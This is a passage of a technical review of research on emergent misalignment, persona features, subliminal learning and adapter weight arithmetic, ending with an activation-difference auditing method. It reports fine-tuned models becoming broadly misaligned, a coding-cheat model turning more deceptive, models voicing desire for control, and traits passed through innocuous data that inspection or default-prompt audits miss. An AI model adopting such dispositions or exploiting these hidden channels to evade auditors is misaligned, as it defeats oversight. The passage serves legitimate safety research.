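A rank-1 adapter that writes to the residual stream is close to a steering vector, because it can only add multiples of its column b. Soligo and colleagues made a model misaligned with a single such adapter, and its b had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. That similarity is slightly above chance, which is surprisingly low given that both vectors make the model misaligned.

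One possible reason is that b combines the misalignment direction with much larger components that don't affect the behaviour. Suppose b goes 1 unit along the misalignment direction and 25 units perpendicular to it. Its length is then about 25.02, so its cosine with the misalignment direction is about 0.04. Adding b still moves the activation as far along the misalignment direction as adding a vector of length 1 that points exactly that way.

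Soligo and colleagues tested this by removing the misalignment direction from b, which reduced misalignment by 30%. So b contains some of the direction, but most of the adapter's effect remained without it. Ablating the direction from the whole residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The adapter can add only b at that layer, so the larger drop probably comes from also removing what the base model contributes along that direction.

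The rest of the effect may come from later layers that respond to both vectors in the same way. For example, a layer that adds two coordinates will output 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), although these vectors are perpendicular. Soligo and colleagues steered separately with b and with the misalignment direction, then compared the changes further downstream. The cosine similarity between these changes reached 0.42, well above what random vectors gave.

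The two explanations are compatible, and both seem to be partly true. A low cosine similarity between two adapters' weights is therefore weak evidence that they produce different dispositions. Comparing activations several layers later is a better way to find what the adapters have in common.

### Why training finds the general solution

A model could, in principle, learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why the model's behaviour usually changes more broadly. The answer wasn't obvious, since experts in a survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

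They first had to produce the narrow solution. Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects didn't work, so they penalised the unwanted changes directly:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + β · KL divergence from the original model on other topics

A general change in character alters answers about money or politics, which makes the second term large, so training has to produce a change that acts mainly when the topic is medicine. Training did produce such a change. This narrow solution also had its own direction in activation space, so Soligo and colleagues could compare it with the general solution in three ways.

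The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning it reduced the training loss more for a parameter change of the same size. It therefore needs a smaller change to reach a given loss. LoRA training starts with no change to the model and moves away gradually, so it plausibly reaches the general solution first.

The general solution was also more stable than the narrow one, since perturbing the learned directions raised its training loss less. Training is noisy, so a solution that tolerates small errors should be easier to find and keep.

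Finally, for a change of the same size, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. Soligo and colleagues call this effect significance. The result suggests that the general direction was already important in the model before fine-tuning on bad advice.

These measurements describe why training favoured one solution in cases where the outcome was already known. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and say they haven't used them to predict how a new dataset will generalise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some independent support. They tried different learning schedules to look for other solutions, but found no strong run that matched the training loss and had better alignment on other topics.

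Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints fit this account less well. If the general solution is easier to learn, the bad behaviour should appear along with the coding skill, but in their checkpoints it appears well after. Insecure code may differ from advice in this respect too.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that breaks an activation down into a few active features, each with its own direction. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, which they narrowed down in steps.

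1. They took nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen on 44 test prompts. They kept 1,000 features with large increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which made them behave better.
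4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several other features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature's activation increased more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

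Steering tests whether a feature can cause the behaviour, so it gives much stronger evidence of the feature's role than the feature's name does. It doesn't show that fine-tuning acts only through these ten features. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on advice were more likely to harm the user with bad advice. A single misalignment rate doesn't capture these differences, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found with other models.

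The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Misaligned behaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

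Reversing the misalignment took little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the health-advice training may have suppressed the broad misalignment without removing the learned tendency to write insecure code.

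Later work gives more reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length largely explained why realignment also seemed almost immediate. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which certain contexts, some of them harmless, brought the misalignment back after three kinds of treatment, though the treatments made this less frequent.

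### A bad character or something simpler?

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious or reckless character is more likely to give bad advice, so when the model is trained on bad advice, strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The model then also shows the character's other habits, including ones absent from that data.

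Their reinforcement learning experiments support this. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A score contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so the model probably already had some general representation of bad behaviour to draw on. The model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

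Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

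The villains a model imitates apparently don't have to be AIs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) altered what models read about AI during pretraining, in one case by adding more text about well-behaved systems. The added text made models better behaved at first, but all the models became misaligned after training on bad advice, and their answers were about equally extreme.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, and they reject the persona explanation. Before harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt's activation in the base model was from the average activation of the training prompts. After training, the models gave more evil answers to prompts that had been closer to this average. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of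 model and dataset. A model instructed to be evil in its system prompt showed no such pattern.

This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that would be equally evil everywhere. It is weaker evidence against a partial change, since training could strengthen a bad character more on some prompts than on others. The results for the three advice datasets may also be confounded, because prompts near the training data tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this problem and still showed the pattern.

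Harmless data can also produce the effect. The post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports it in a model trained to bring up excrement in conversation. The author considers whether such talk violates some human norm, but finds that explanation very vague. Perhaps any consistent departure from how an assistant normally talks weakens its usual character and leads to some bad behaviour.

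Different departures from a model's usual behaviour produce different models, so the departure alone doesn't explain the result. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, models trained on helpful answers full of swearing became verbally aggressive but mostly stayed helpful. Their lapses tended towards selfishness, whereas models trained on harmful data often sounded like cartoon villains. This fits the idea that a model picks up whatever character its training data suggest. Judge models also marked down profanity even when told to ignore tone, so some of the measured misalignment may only reflect the swearing.

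On balance, the features and the profanity result favour a weaker version of the persona explanation than "the model became evil". Fine-tuning strengthens a persona, which is a cluster of related dispositions that the base model could already express, and how strongly they appear depends on the prompt. Showing that the model values harm would take further evidence, such as the model giving something up to cause it.

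### Subliminal learning

In these experiments, someone who read the training data could usually find the bad or strange examples. This is much harder with subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can acquire another model's preference from data that seem unrelated to that preference.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. In a system prompt, researchers tell a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any reference to owls and fine-tune a student, another copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now tends to choose owls. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment in this way.

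van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. A student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model.

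Blank and colleagues explain how training on a teacher model's numbers can give a student the teacher's preference. The teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector. Adding this vector makes the model more likely to favour owls. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, because of how the model's weights happen to be arranged. Training the student to produce those numbers pushes its activations in the same direction, which makes it favour owls too.

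Ablating the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the transfer. Preferences for animals whose vectors failed to steer the model, such as raccoons and giraffes, didn't transfer. This explanation also accounts for why Cloud and colleagues needed a shared base model, since the vector's accidental effect on numbers would differ in a model with other weights.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on low-rank training. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment may also depend on rank, since *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) found that it peaked at around rank 50.

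The transferred preference also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who used only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

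Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that transfer does not strictly require LoRA or a shared base model. They obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and between models that differed in initial weights, size or architecture. The table gives the number of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among them.

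| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer still works best by far when the teacher and student share a base model. Many of the strongest transfers between different base models also came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of this ability to a student with the same base through answers to unrelated questions, but passed none to a student with a different base.

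Inspecting the training data may not reveal any of this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers from a panda-loving teacher model from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's prompt from such datasets, even ones that had failed to change a student. Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of the numbers alone preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Simple statistics might therefore detect only some cases.

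It is safer to know which model wrote the training data, and under what instructions, than to rely on reading the data. This also applies to character training. In the second round of Open Character Training, each model learns from text it wrote with the persona's constitution in its prompt, so the teacher and student are nearly identical. Even if researchers deleted every sentence that expressed the persona, the remaining text might still pass on some of the persona.

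## Comparing and combining adapters as weight differences

Since the training data may not reveal what an adapter has learned, researchers also examine the adapter itself. They compute the weight difference (α/r)·BA for each weight matrix, then join the entries of all these differences into one long vector. The base model has no adapter, so its vector is zero.

Ordinary vector operations then apply to adapters. Multiplying the vector by 2 doubles the change to every weight, multiplying it by −1 reverses every change, and adding two vectors makes both changes at once. Each result is another set of weight changes, so a researcher can apply it to the base model and see how the model behaves.

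The arithmetic has to use the product BA and not B and A separately. Reversing the signs of both matrices does nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Adding the matrices separately goes wrong too:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter.

Cosine similarity also works on these vectors, and one can compute it from the small matrices without multiplying them out, as *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* explains. At rank 1, the formula for a single weight matrix is short:

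cosine of the weight differences = cosine(b₁, b₂) × cosine(a₁, a₂)

Two adapters therefore have similar weights only if they write similar directions and read similar directions from the input. This matters when adapters start from different random values.

### Task arithmetic

The method comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). A task vector τ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the pretrained model's weights, and the edited model is

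θ_new = θ + λτ

where θ is the original weights and λ sets the strength. A λ of 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding several task vectors produced a model that could do all the tasks, sometimes better than models fine-tuned on one of them. A negative λ weakened an ability.

Adding two weight differences doesn't necessarily add their effects on the model's output. Within one matrix, the effects add exactly, since (W + D₁ + D₂)z = Wz + D₁z + D₂z for any weight differences D₁ and D₂ and input z. But the next layer receives a changed input and processes it nonlinearly, so the two changes interact. For example, if each change multiplies some quantity by 1.1, together they multiply it by 1.21, while adding the effects gives 1.20. If each change doubles the quantity, together they multiply it by 4, while adding the effects gives 3. Addition should therefore work best for small changes.

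*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether small weight changes fully explain why task arithmetic works. The researchers replaced image models with linear approximations, in which the effects of weight changes add exactly. Accuracy after adding tasks fell, so the original models had also relied on nonlinear effects. The linear versions were better at negation, however. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that addition relies on the task vectors being nearly perpendicular, because otherwise they interfere.

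### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied task arithmetic to personality. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues expressing a high or low level of one Big Five trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten conditions. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ten personality vectors. To measure the traits, they interviewed the models with questionnaire items and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 5.

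Changing the strength of a single vector largely controlled how strongly the trait appeared. Between strengths of 0.1 and 2, the correlation between strength and trait score was above 0.9, and agreeableness scores on Llama ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. At a strength of 1, the low-agreeableness model's output expressed interest only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At 2, the output included the line "you're just a pawn in my game."

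The vectors also worked in other models built on the same Llama model. A model trained to play Beethoven had described itself as shy and inhibited. With the high-extraversion vector added, it replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy," and its extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9.

Combining all five traits was harder, and the average correlation between intended strength and score fell to about 0.58. Using DaRE to reduce interference, by randomly deleting half of each vector's entries and doubling the rest, raised the correlation to 0.65. A prompt describing the desired personality reached 0.83, so prompting was still the better way to set five traits together on this measure.

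Negation largely failed, although Sun and colleagues conclude that subtracting a low-trait vector raises the trait. In their own scores, subtracting the low-openness vector lowered openness from 4.24 to 3.44, and the other four traits also ended below the base model. The models had begun to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings.

The likely reason is that the ten vectors have a lot in common. All their cosine similarities were above 0.3, even between the high and low versions of a trait. Write the two versions as

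high = c + t and low = c − t

where c is what both learned, such as a conversational style, and t is the trait. Subtracting the low vector from the base model gives −c + t. This adds the trait but also removes the conversational style. If c and t are perpendicular, a cosine of 0.3 between high and low implies that c has nearly twice the squared length of t, so the subtraction removes more than it adds.

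Half the difference between the two vectors, (high − low)/2, is t alone, so someone who wants to raise a trait by arithmetic could add this instead of subtracting the low vector.

### Scaling, inverting and mixing Big Five adapters

*Persona Cartography* had more success with negation. Baines and colleagues multiplied their high-neuroticism adapter by −1 and applied it to Gemma 3 27B, the model that becomes frustrated by impossible puzzles. This made its outbursts rarer, much as the adapter trained for low neuroticism did. The negated low-neuroticism adapter likewise resembled the high-neuroticism one.

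Baines and colleagues' adapters also differ as vectors from those of Sun and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, every adapter for raising a trait had a negative cosine with the one for lowering it. The training method probably explains much of this difference. Sun and colleagues trained on example dialogues alone, so every adapter picked up whatever the dialogues had in common. Baines and colleagues used preference pairs, where habits shared by both responses largely cancel. When they trained without pairs written entirely by the teacher, the high and low adapters no longer fell neatly on opposite sides of the base model.

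Adding two adapters together approximately combined their effects. With the sum of an adapter for low conscientiousness and one for high extraversion, the model showed nearly the same conscientiousness as with the first alone and nearly the same extraversion as with the second alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

The high-agreeableness adapter made Llama comply with fewer jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests, while the high-conscientiousness adapter had little effect on either. A scaled combination of the two reduced harmful compliance with hardly any extra refusals of harmless requests. Adding the separate effects would predict a worse result, since conscientiousness alone didn't reduce refusals. The scaling may explain the difference, or the two adapters may interact.

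Applying adapters at high strength can damage the model. Baines and colleagues combined five adapters, one per trait, with random strengths. Llama's score on the MMLU exam stayed fairly stable until the strengths summed to about 2, after which losses became much more likely. Larger models tolerated higher combined strengths. Sun and colleagues also found that Llama followed instructions less well once the combined strength passed 2.

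### A component that separated every adapter from the base model

Baines and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA) to their ten Llama adapters. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The ten adapters and the base model make eleven points, so at most ten components are needed to describe all the variation among them.

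On the first four components, each trait's raising and lowering adapters lay on opposite sides of the base model. The tenth and smallest component separated the base model from all ten adapters. The control adapter had shown that the training procedure itself changes behaviour, so Baines and colleagues wondered whether this component came from the procedure. They shifted the adapters along it to try to get cleaner traits, but this removed the traits instead.

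The geometry alone may explain this component, which can appear even if the training procedure left no common trace. For example, suppose two unrelated adapters sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the base model at (0, 0). The points vary most along the diagonal from one adapter to the other. Along the other diagonal, both adapters sit at 0.71 and the base model at 0, so the smallest component separates the base model from both adapters. The same happens with ten perpendicular adapters of equal length.

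Adding the control adapter to the plot would test this better. If the component represents the procedure, the control should lie near the other adapters, whereas an unrelated adapter would lie near the base model.

### A map of 134 traits

The Big Five describe people, and a model's dispositions might be organised differently. Baines and colleagues applied a 72-item questionnaire to 2,500 conversations with Llama and found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They could train one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, but both also reduced epistemic caution.

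*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) starts from many more traits. It is a working draft from September, and some of its experiments are unfinished. The researchers trained an adapter on Qwen3.5-4B for each of 134 adjectives, such as "kind", "shy" and "careless". A hundred of these are standard markers of the Big Five, and the other 34 come from a larger list of personality words. All the adapters used rank 64, the same 445 prompts and the same random starting values. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the preference-training round alone.

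The adjectives' meanings predicted the cosines fairly well. Cosines averaged 0.24 between adjectives for the same end of a Big Five trait and −0.08 between adjectives for opposite ends. The researchers then used factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, which is used to find a few dimensions that explain why some ratings go together. They used the cosines in place of correlations between people's ratings.

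| Recovered factor | Closest Big Five trait | Congruence | Change in trait score, factor subtracted | Change in trait score, factor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 0.68 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

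Congruence is 1 for identical factors, and psychologists usually want at least 0.85 for a fair match, which none of the five factors reaches. The number five is also partly an assumption. *Weight-space geometry* reports that one standard method for choosing the number of factors suggested nine, or five under a stricter setting, and that the researchers extracted five because they had hypothesised five.

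The last two columns come from adding each factor's direction to the base model's weights, or subtracting it, and having a judge model score the replies from 1 to 7. For fearful withdrawal, adding the direction pushes the model towards calm. The amount added or subtracted is the size of one adapter, according to *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, on the companion site for the Personality in weight space project. The draft gives twice that size because its calculation left out a factor of 2.

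Steering with warmth changed agreeableness about ten times as much as it changed the other four scores on average. Fearful withdrawal changed all five scores by similar amounts, so steering with it can't control emotional stability alone.

### What the two control sets rule out

Factor analysis can find patterns in almost any data, so the researchers trained two further sets of 100 adapters as controls (described in *The null control arms*). In one, the shuffled set, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of each trait's pairs, so that half the data pushed towards the trait and half away from it. These adapters had no common structure, and factor analysis found no factors.

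For the permuted set, the researchers gave each trait name another trait's complete dataset, so the adapter called "cold" was trained on the data for "pleasant". This set had as much structure as the real one, with eight factors, but the structure was unrelated to the names. When the researchers relabelled each adapter by its training data, they recovered the original five factors almost perfectly, with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00.

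So the partial match with the Big Five depends on what the training data contained, and the analysis wouldn't produce it from just any collection of adapters. The permuted set also shows how little one can conclude from differences between adapters alone. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) presents a two-dimensional plot in which adapters for different traits, and for different levels of one trait, are well separated. Any set of adapters trained on sufficiently different texts might separate in the same way. A reviewer quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) made a similar complaint about another weight-space study of personas, which had compared its directions only with random ones. The reviewer wanted a model fine-tuned on general instruction data as a further control.

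The map could reflect the training text rather than the model, and neither control set rules this out. A teacher model probably writes similar replies for "kind" and "warm", and training on similar text produces similar weights. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* describes an earlier set of 100 adapters on another model, whose weights did no better than an embedding of the training text (a vector that summarises its meaning).

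The researchers also compared the map of traits in the weights with one made from activations. They gave the unmodified Qwen each trait's constitution as a system prompt, averaged its activations over 64 questions, and subtracted the averages without the prompt. (*PERSONA* does similar arithmetic with trait vectors taken from activations.) When the researchers rotated and rescaled one map to fit the other, the traits' positions in the weights accounted for 74% of the variation in their positions in the activations, compared with 4% when the traits were shuffled. So prompting the base model arranges these traits much as training does. But the training data and the prompts came from the same constitutions, so similar wording could explain part of the agreement.

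The map may also not show some changes that matter. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring, and separately on honest examples as a control. The *Behaviour* section of Personality in weight space reports that each model moved only about 1% as far on the map as a trait adapter does. The judge found no significant personality difference between the two models. Perhaps the training was too weak, or a model can learn to cheat without becoming noticeably less kind or careful.

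### A shared habit found in the weights

There was stronger evidence of a common direction after the second round of character training, in which each model learns from its self-descriptions. All 134 adapters from that round had a cosine similarity of about 0.39 with a single direction.

Adding the adapters' common part to the base model raised the share of replies written in the first person and in character from 0 to 46%. A reply that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" now began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". Adding half of the adapters and subtracting the other half, which cancels the common part, had no such effect.

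This habit raises the cosine between any two of the adapters, whatever their traits. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.39 with a common direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.39², or 0.15, with each other. Adapters for adjectives with opposite meanings had an average cosine of −0.08 after the first round and 0.12 after the second. A positive cosine between a caring adapter and a cruel one could therefore come entirely from the way both learned to talk about themselves. The common direction may not be specific to personas, since the researchers had not yet run the same training without a trait.

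### Do the effects of mixtures add up?

If positions on the map predicted behaviour, mixing two directions should produce the sum of their effects. *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* describes ten such mixtures. Each direction was the average adapter for one end of a Big Five trait minus the average for the other end. The changes in the five judged scores typically differed from the predicted change by 53% of that prediction, about two and a half times what noise in the judge would cause.

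Part of the deviation may come from how the test was done. The researchers scaled the mixtures down so that they were no larger than a single ingredient, which leaves each of two ingredients at 71% strength. According to the description, the results were compared with the full sum, so even perfectly additive effects would show a deviation of 29%. The scaling can't explain the worst cases, where the deviation was larger than the predicted effect itself.

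The companion site says "Reinforcing mixtures compose; opposing ones do not." The figures support this only weakly. Extraversion minus conscientiousness did badly at most doses, but agreeableness minus intellect, the only other mixture with a subtraction, was unremarkable. The largest deviation, 184%, came from agreeableness plus conscientiousness at half the size of one adapter.

*Persona Cartography* describes its mixtures as approximately additive. Its clearest example concerns the two traits being adjusted, and Baines and colleagues also had trouble predicting the other three. The Qwen test counts errors on all five, so the findings need not conflict. A developer who wants a more careful and more outgoing assistant can probably get one by adding adapters, but will have to measure what else has changed.

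### Why the same trait can have a cosine near zero

The researchers retrained the adapters for 40 of the 134 traits on the same data with a different random start. The average cosine between the old and new adapters for the same trait was 0.018. The project's analysis script output the verdict "The geometry is seed noise" and marked every other result void. The researchers later withdrew that verdict because a cosine this low is expected from the mathematics of LoRA.

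Two adapters can do nearly the same thing on typical inputs even when the cosine between their weight differences is zero. Suppose activations are usually close to (1, 1). One rank-1 adapter reads the first coordinate, with a₁ = (1, 0), and another reads the second, with a₂ = (0, 1). Both write b = (0, 3), so each adds (0, 3) on the input (1, 1). The cosine is zero because a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. The adapters add different amounts only when the input's two coordinates differ. On (1.1, 0.9), for example, they add (0, 3.3) and (0, 2.7).

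In a real adapter, A's random initial values largely determine which input directions it reads. B starts at zero, and most of the learning happens there. In the preference-training round, A changed by only about 1.5% of its length, so each adapter kept reading nearly the same 64 directions, out of 2,560 in Qwen3.5-4B's activations.

Let G be the change that training would make to a matrix if it could use every input direction. A LoRA adapter gets roughly GP, where P keeps the part of the input that lies in its own 64 directions. On average this preserves r/d of the squared length of G, with r the rank and d the number of input dimensions. For two traits with ideal changes G₁ and G₂, write ⟨ , ⟩ for the dot product of two weight differences:

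same start: ⟨G₁P, G₂P⟩ ≈ (r/d) · ⟨G₁, G₂⟩

different starts: ⟨G₁P, G₂P′⟩ ≈ (r/d)² · ⟨G₁, G₂⟩

With different starts, a component of the change has to survive both P and P′, and each keeps only r/d of it. The adapters' lengths are about the same in both cases, so dividing by them gives

cosine with different starts ≈ (r/d) × cosine with the same start

Here r/d is 64/2,560, or 0.025. An adapter has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it should have a cosine of about 0.025 with a version retrained from a different start. Suppose that, with a shared start, "kind" has a cosine of 0.4 with "warm" and 0.1 with "talkative". With different starts, these become 0.010 and 0.0025. Both shrink by the same factor, so the cosine with "warm" is still four times the cosine with "talkative".

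The measurements fit this well. Cosines between the two runs were 0.0265 times the corresponding cosines within the original run, and the two sets correlated at 0.997. *Full OCT persona replication* reports an average cosine of only 0.0018 between runs for traits from different Big Five dimensions. Each of the 40 retrained adapters was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133.

The same-trait figure of 0.018 is a little below the prediction, perhaps because the retraining also changed the order of the data. Changing the order alone has a modest effect. In the earlier Qwen2.5-3B set, adapters trained for the same trait from the same start, but with a new data order, had a cosine of 0.855, compared with 0.099 for different traits.

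The formula is less accurate when A moves further. In the second round of character training, A moved by about 10%, and cosines between runs were 4.6 times larger than predicted. The researchers have not yet explained this. Both runs may have turned A towards the same useful inputs, which would make them more similar than expected by chance.

A low weight cosine therefore doesn't by itself show that two adapters learned different things. Suppose two laboratories each publish a caring adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, trained from different random starts. Even with identical training data, the expected cosine in most matrices is about 64/4,096, or 0.016, at rank 64 and about 0.002 at rank 8. A measured value of 0.01 could mean that the adapters are very similar. Full fine-tuning has no random A, so the cosines that Sun and colleagues reported don't need this correction.

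Starting every adapter from the same A matrix makes the cosines between them much easier to interpret. *Seeded LoRA* also uses the adapters' initialisation, but to merge them without further training. People using published adapters can rarely choose the initialisation, but they can still compare how the adapters in each group are arranged relative to one another if both groups cover the same traits.

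*SeedLoRA* reports that adapters trained on one task with different seeds often have complementary strengths. A researcher can't tell whether two adapters do from a near-zero cosine between their weight differences, and has to run both adapted models on the same text and compare how the adapters change the activations. Two adapters can change the activations in the same way even if they depend on different parts of their input.

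## Reading average activation differences

A researcher can compare how two models process the same texts by subtracting one model's activations from the other's and averaging the differences. Suppose an adapter changes the activation by (5, 2) on one text, (5, −3) on another and (5, 1) on a third. The average difference is (5, 0), because the changes in the second coordinate vary with the text and cancel. Averaging suits LoRA adapters because most of the change they add is the same across texts. It works badly for behaviour that appears only in rare situations. If an adapter shifts the activation by 10 units on one text in a thousand and leaves the others unchanged, the average shift is 0.01.

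### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., October 2025) introduces an auditing method based on this average, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL requires access to both models but not to the fine-tuning data.

1. Both models read 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
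2. The researchers take the middle layer and subtract the base model's activations from the adapted model's on the first five tokens of each sample. They average each position separately, which gives five vectors.
3. They translate each vector into words with two existing tools, the logit lens and Patchscope.
4. They steer the adapted model with each vector and read what it writes.

The first few tokens of a random web page contain very little content, so whatever fine-tuning adds there is probably a general bias rather than a response to the text. Minder and colleagues also checked positions up to the 128th token and found that later positions generally held less information about the training data, though still some.

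The logit lens treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation:

token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(average difference))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, U is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Applying these steps directly to a vector from the middle layer is quick but crude, because the vector would normally pass through all the later layers first.

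Patchscope sends the vector through the model's remaining layers. The adapted model receives a prompt that sets up a copying pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. At the middle layer, the researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the average difference, multiplied by a strength λ. The model tends to continue the pattern, so its next token is a rough translation of the inserted vector. Words from the prompt can also show up in the result, so Minder and colleagues used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. From 30 candidate values of λ, a grader model chose the one that produced the most coherent set of words.

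For a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a version that acquired a preference for cats from training on only number sequences, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best of the five positions, a grader judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model organism. The logit lens gave similar but weaker results.

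Steering a model with the average activation difference produces whole sentences that reveal the training topic. Minder and colleagues added the difference at every token, using the highest strength that left at least 8 of 10 replies coherent. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

### The agent test

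Anyone who already knows what a model learned can easily see it in a list of tokens, so Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent, GPT-5, that hadn't been told. It received the top 20 tokens from both tools at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered reply to each of 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of its own prompts to both models. Comparison agents had only ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts and the replies to prompts they sent themselves. A grader model that was given the training objective scored each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5.

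The test covered 33 model organisms, built from 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad tips for baking cakes or a story that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to conceal a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model.

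| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
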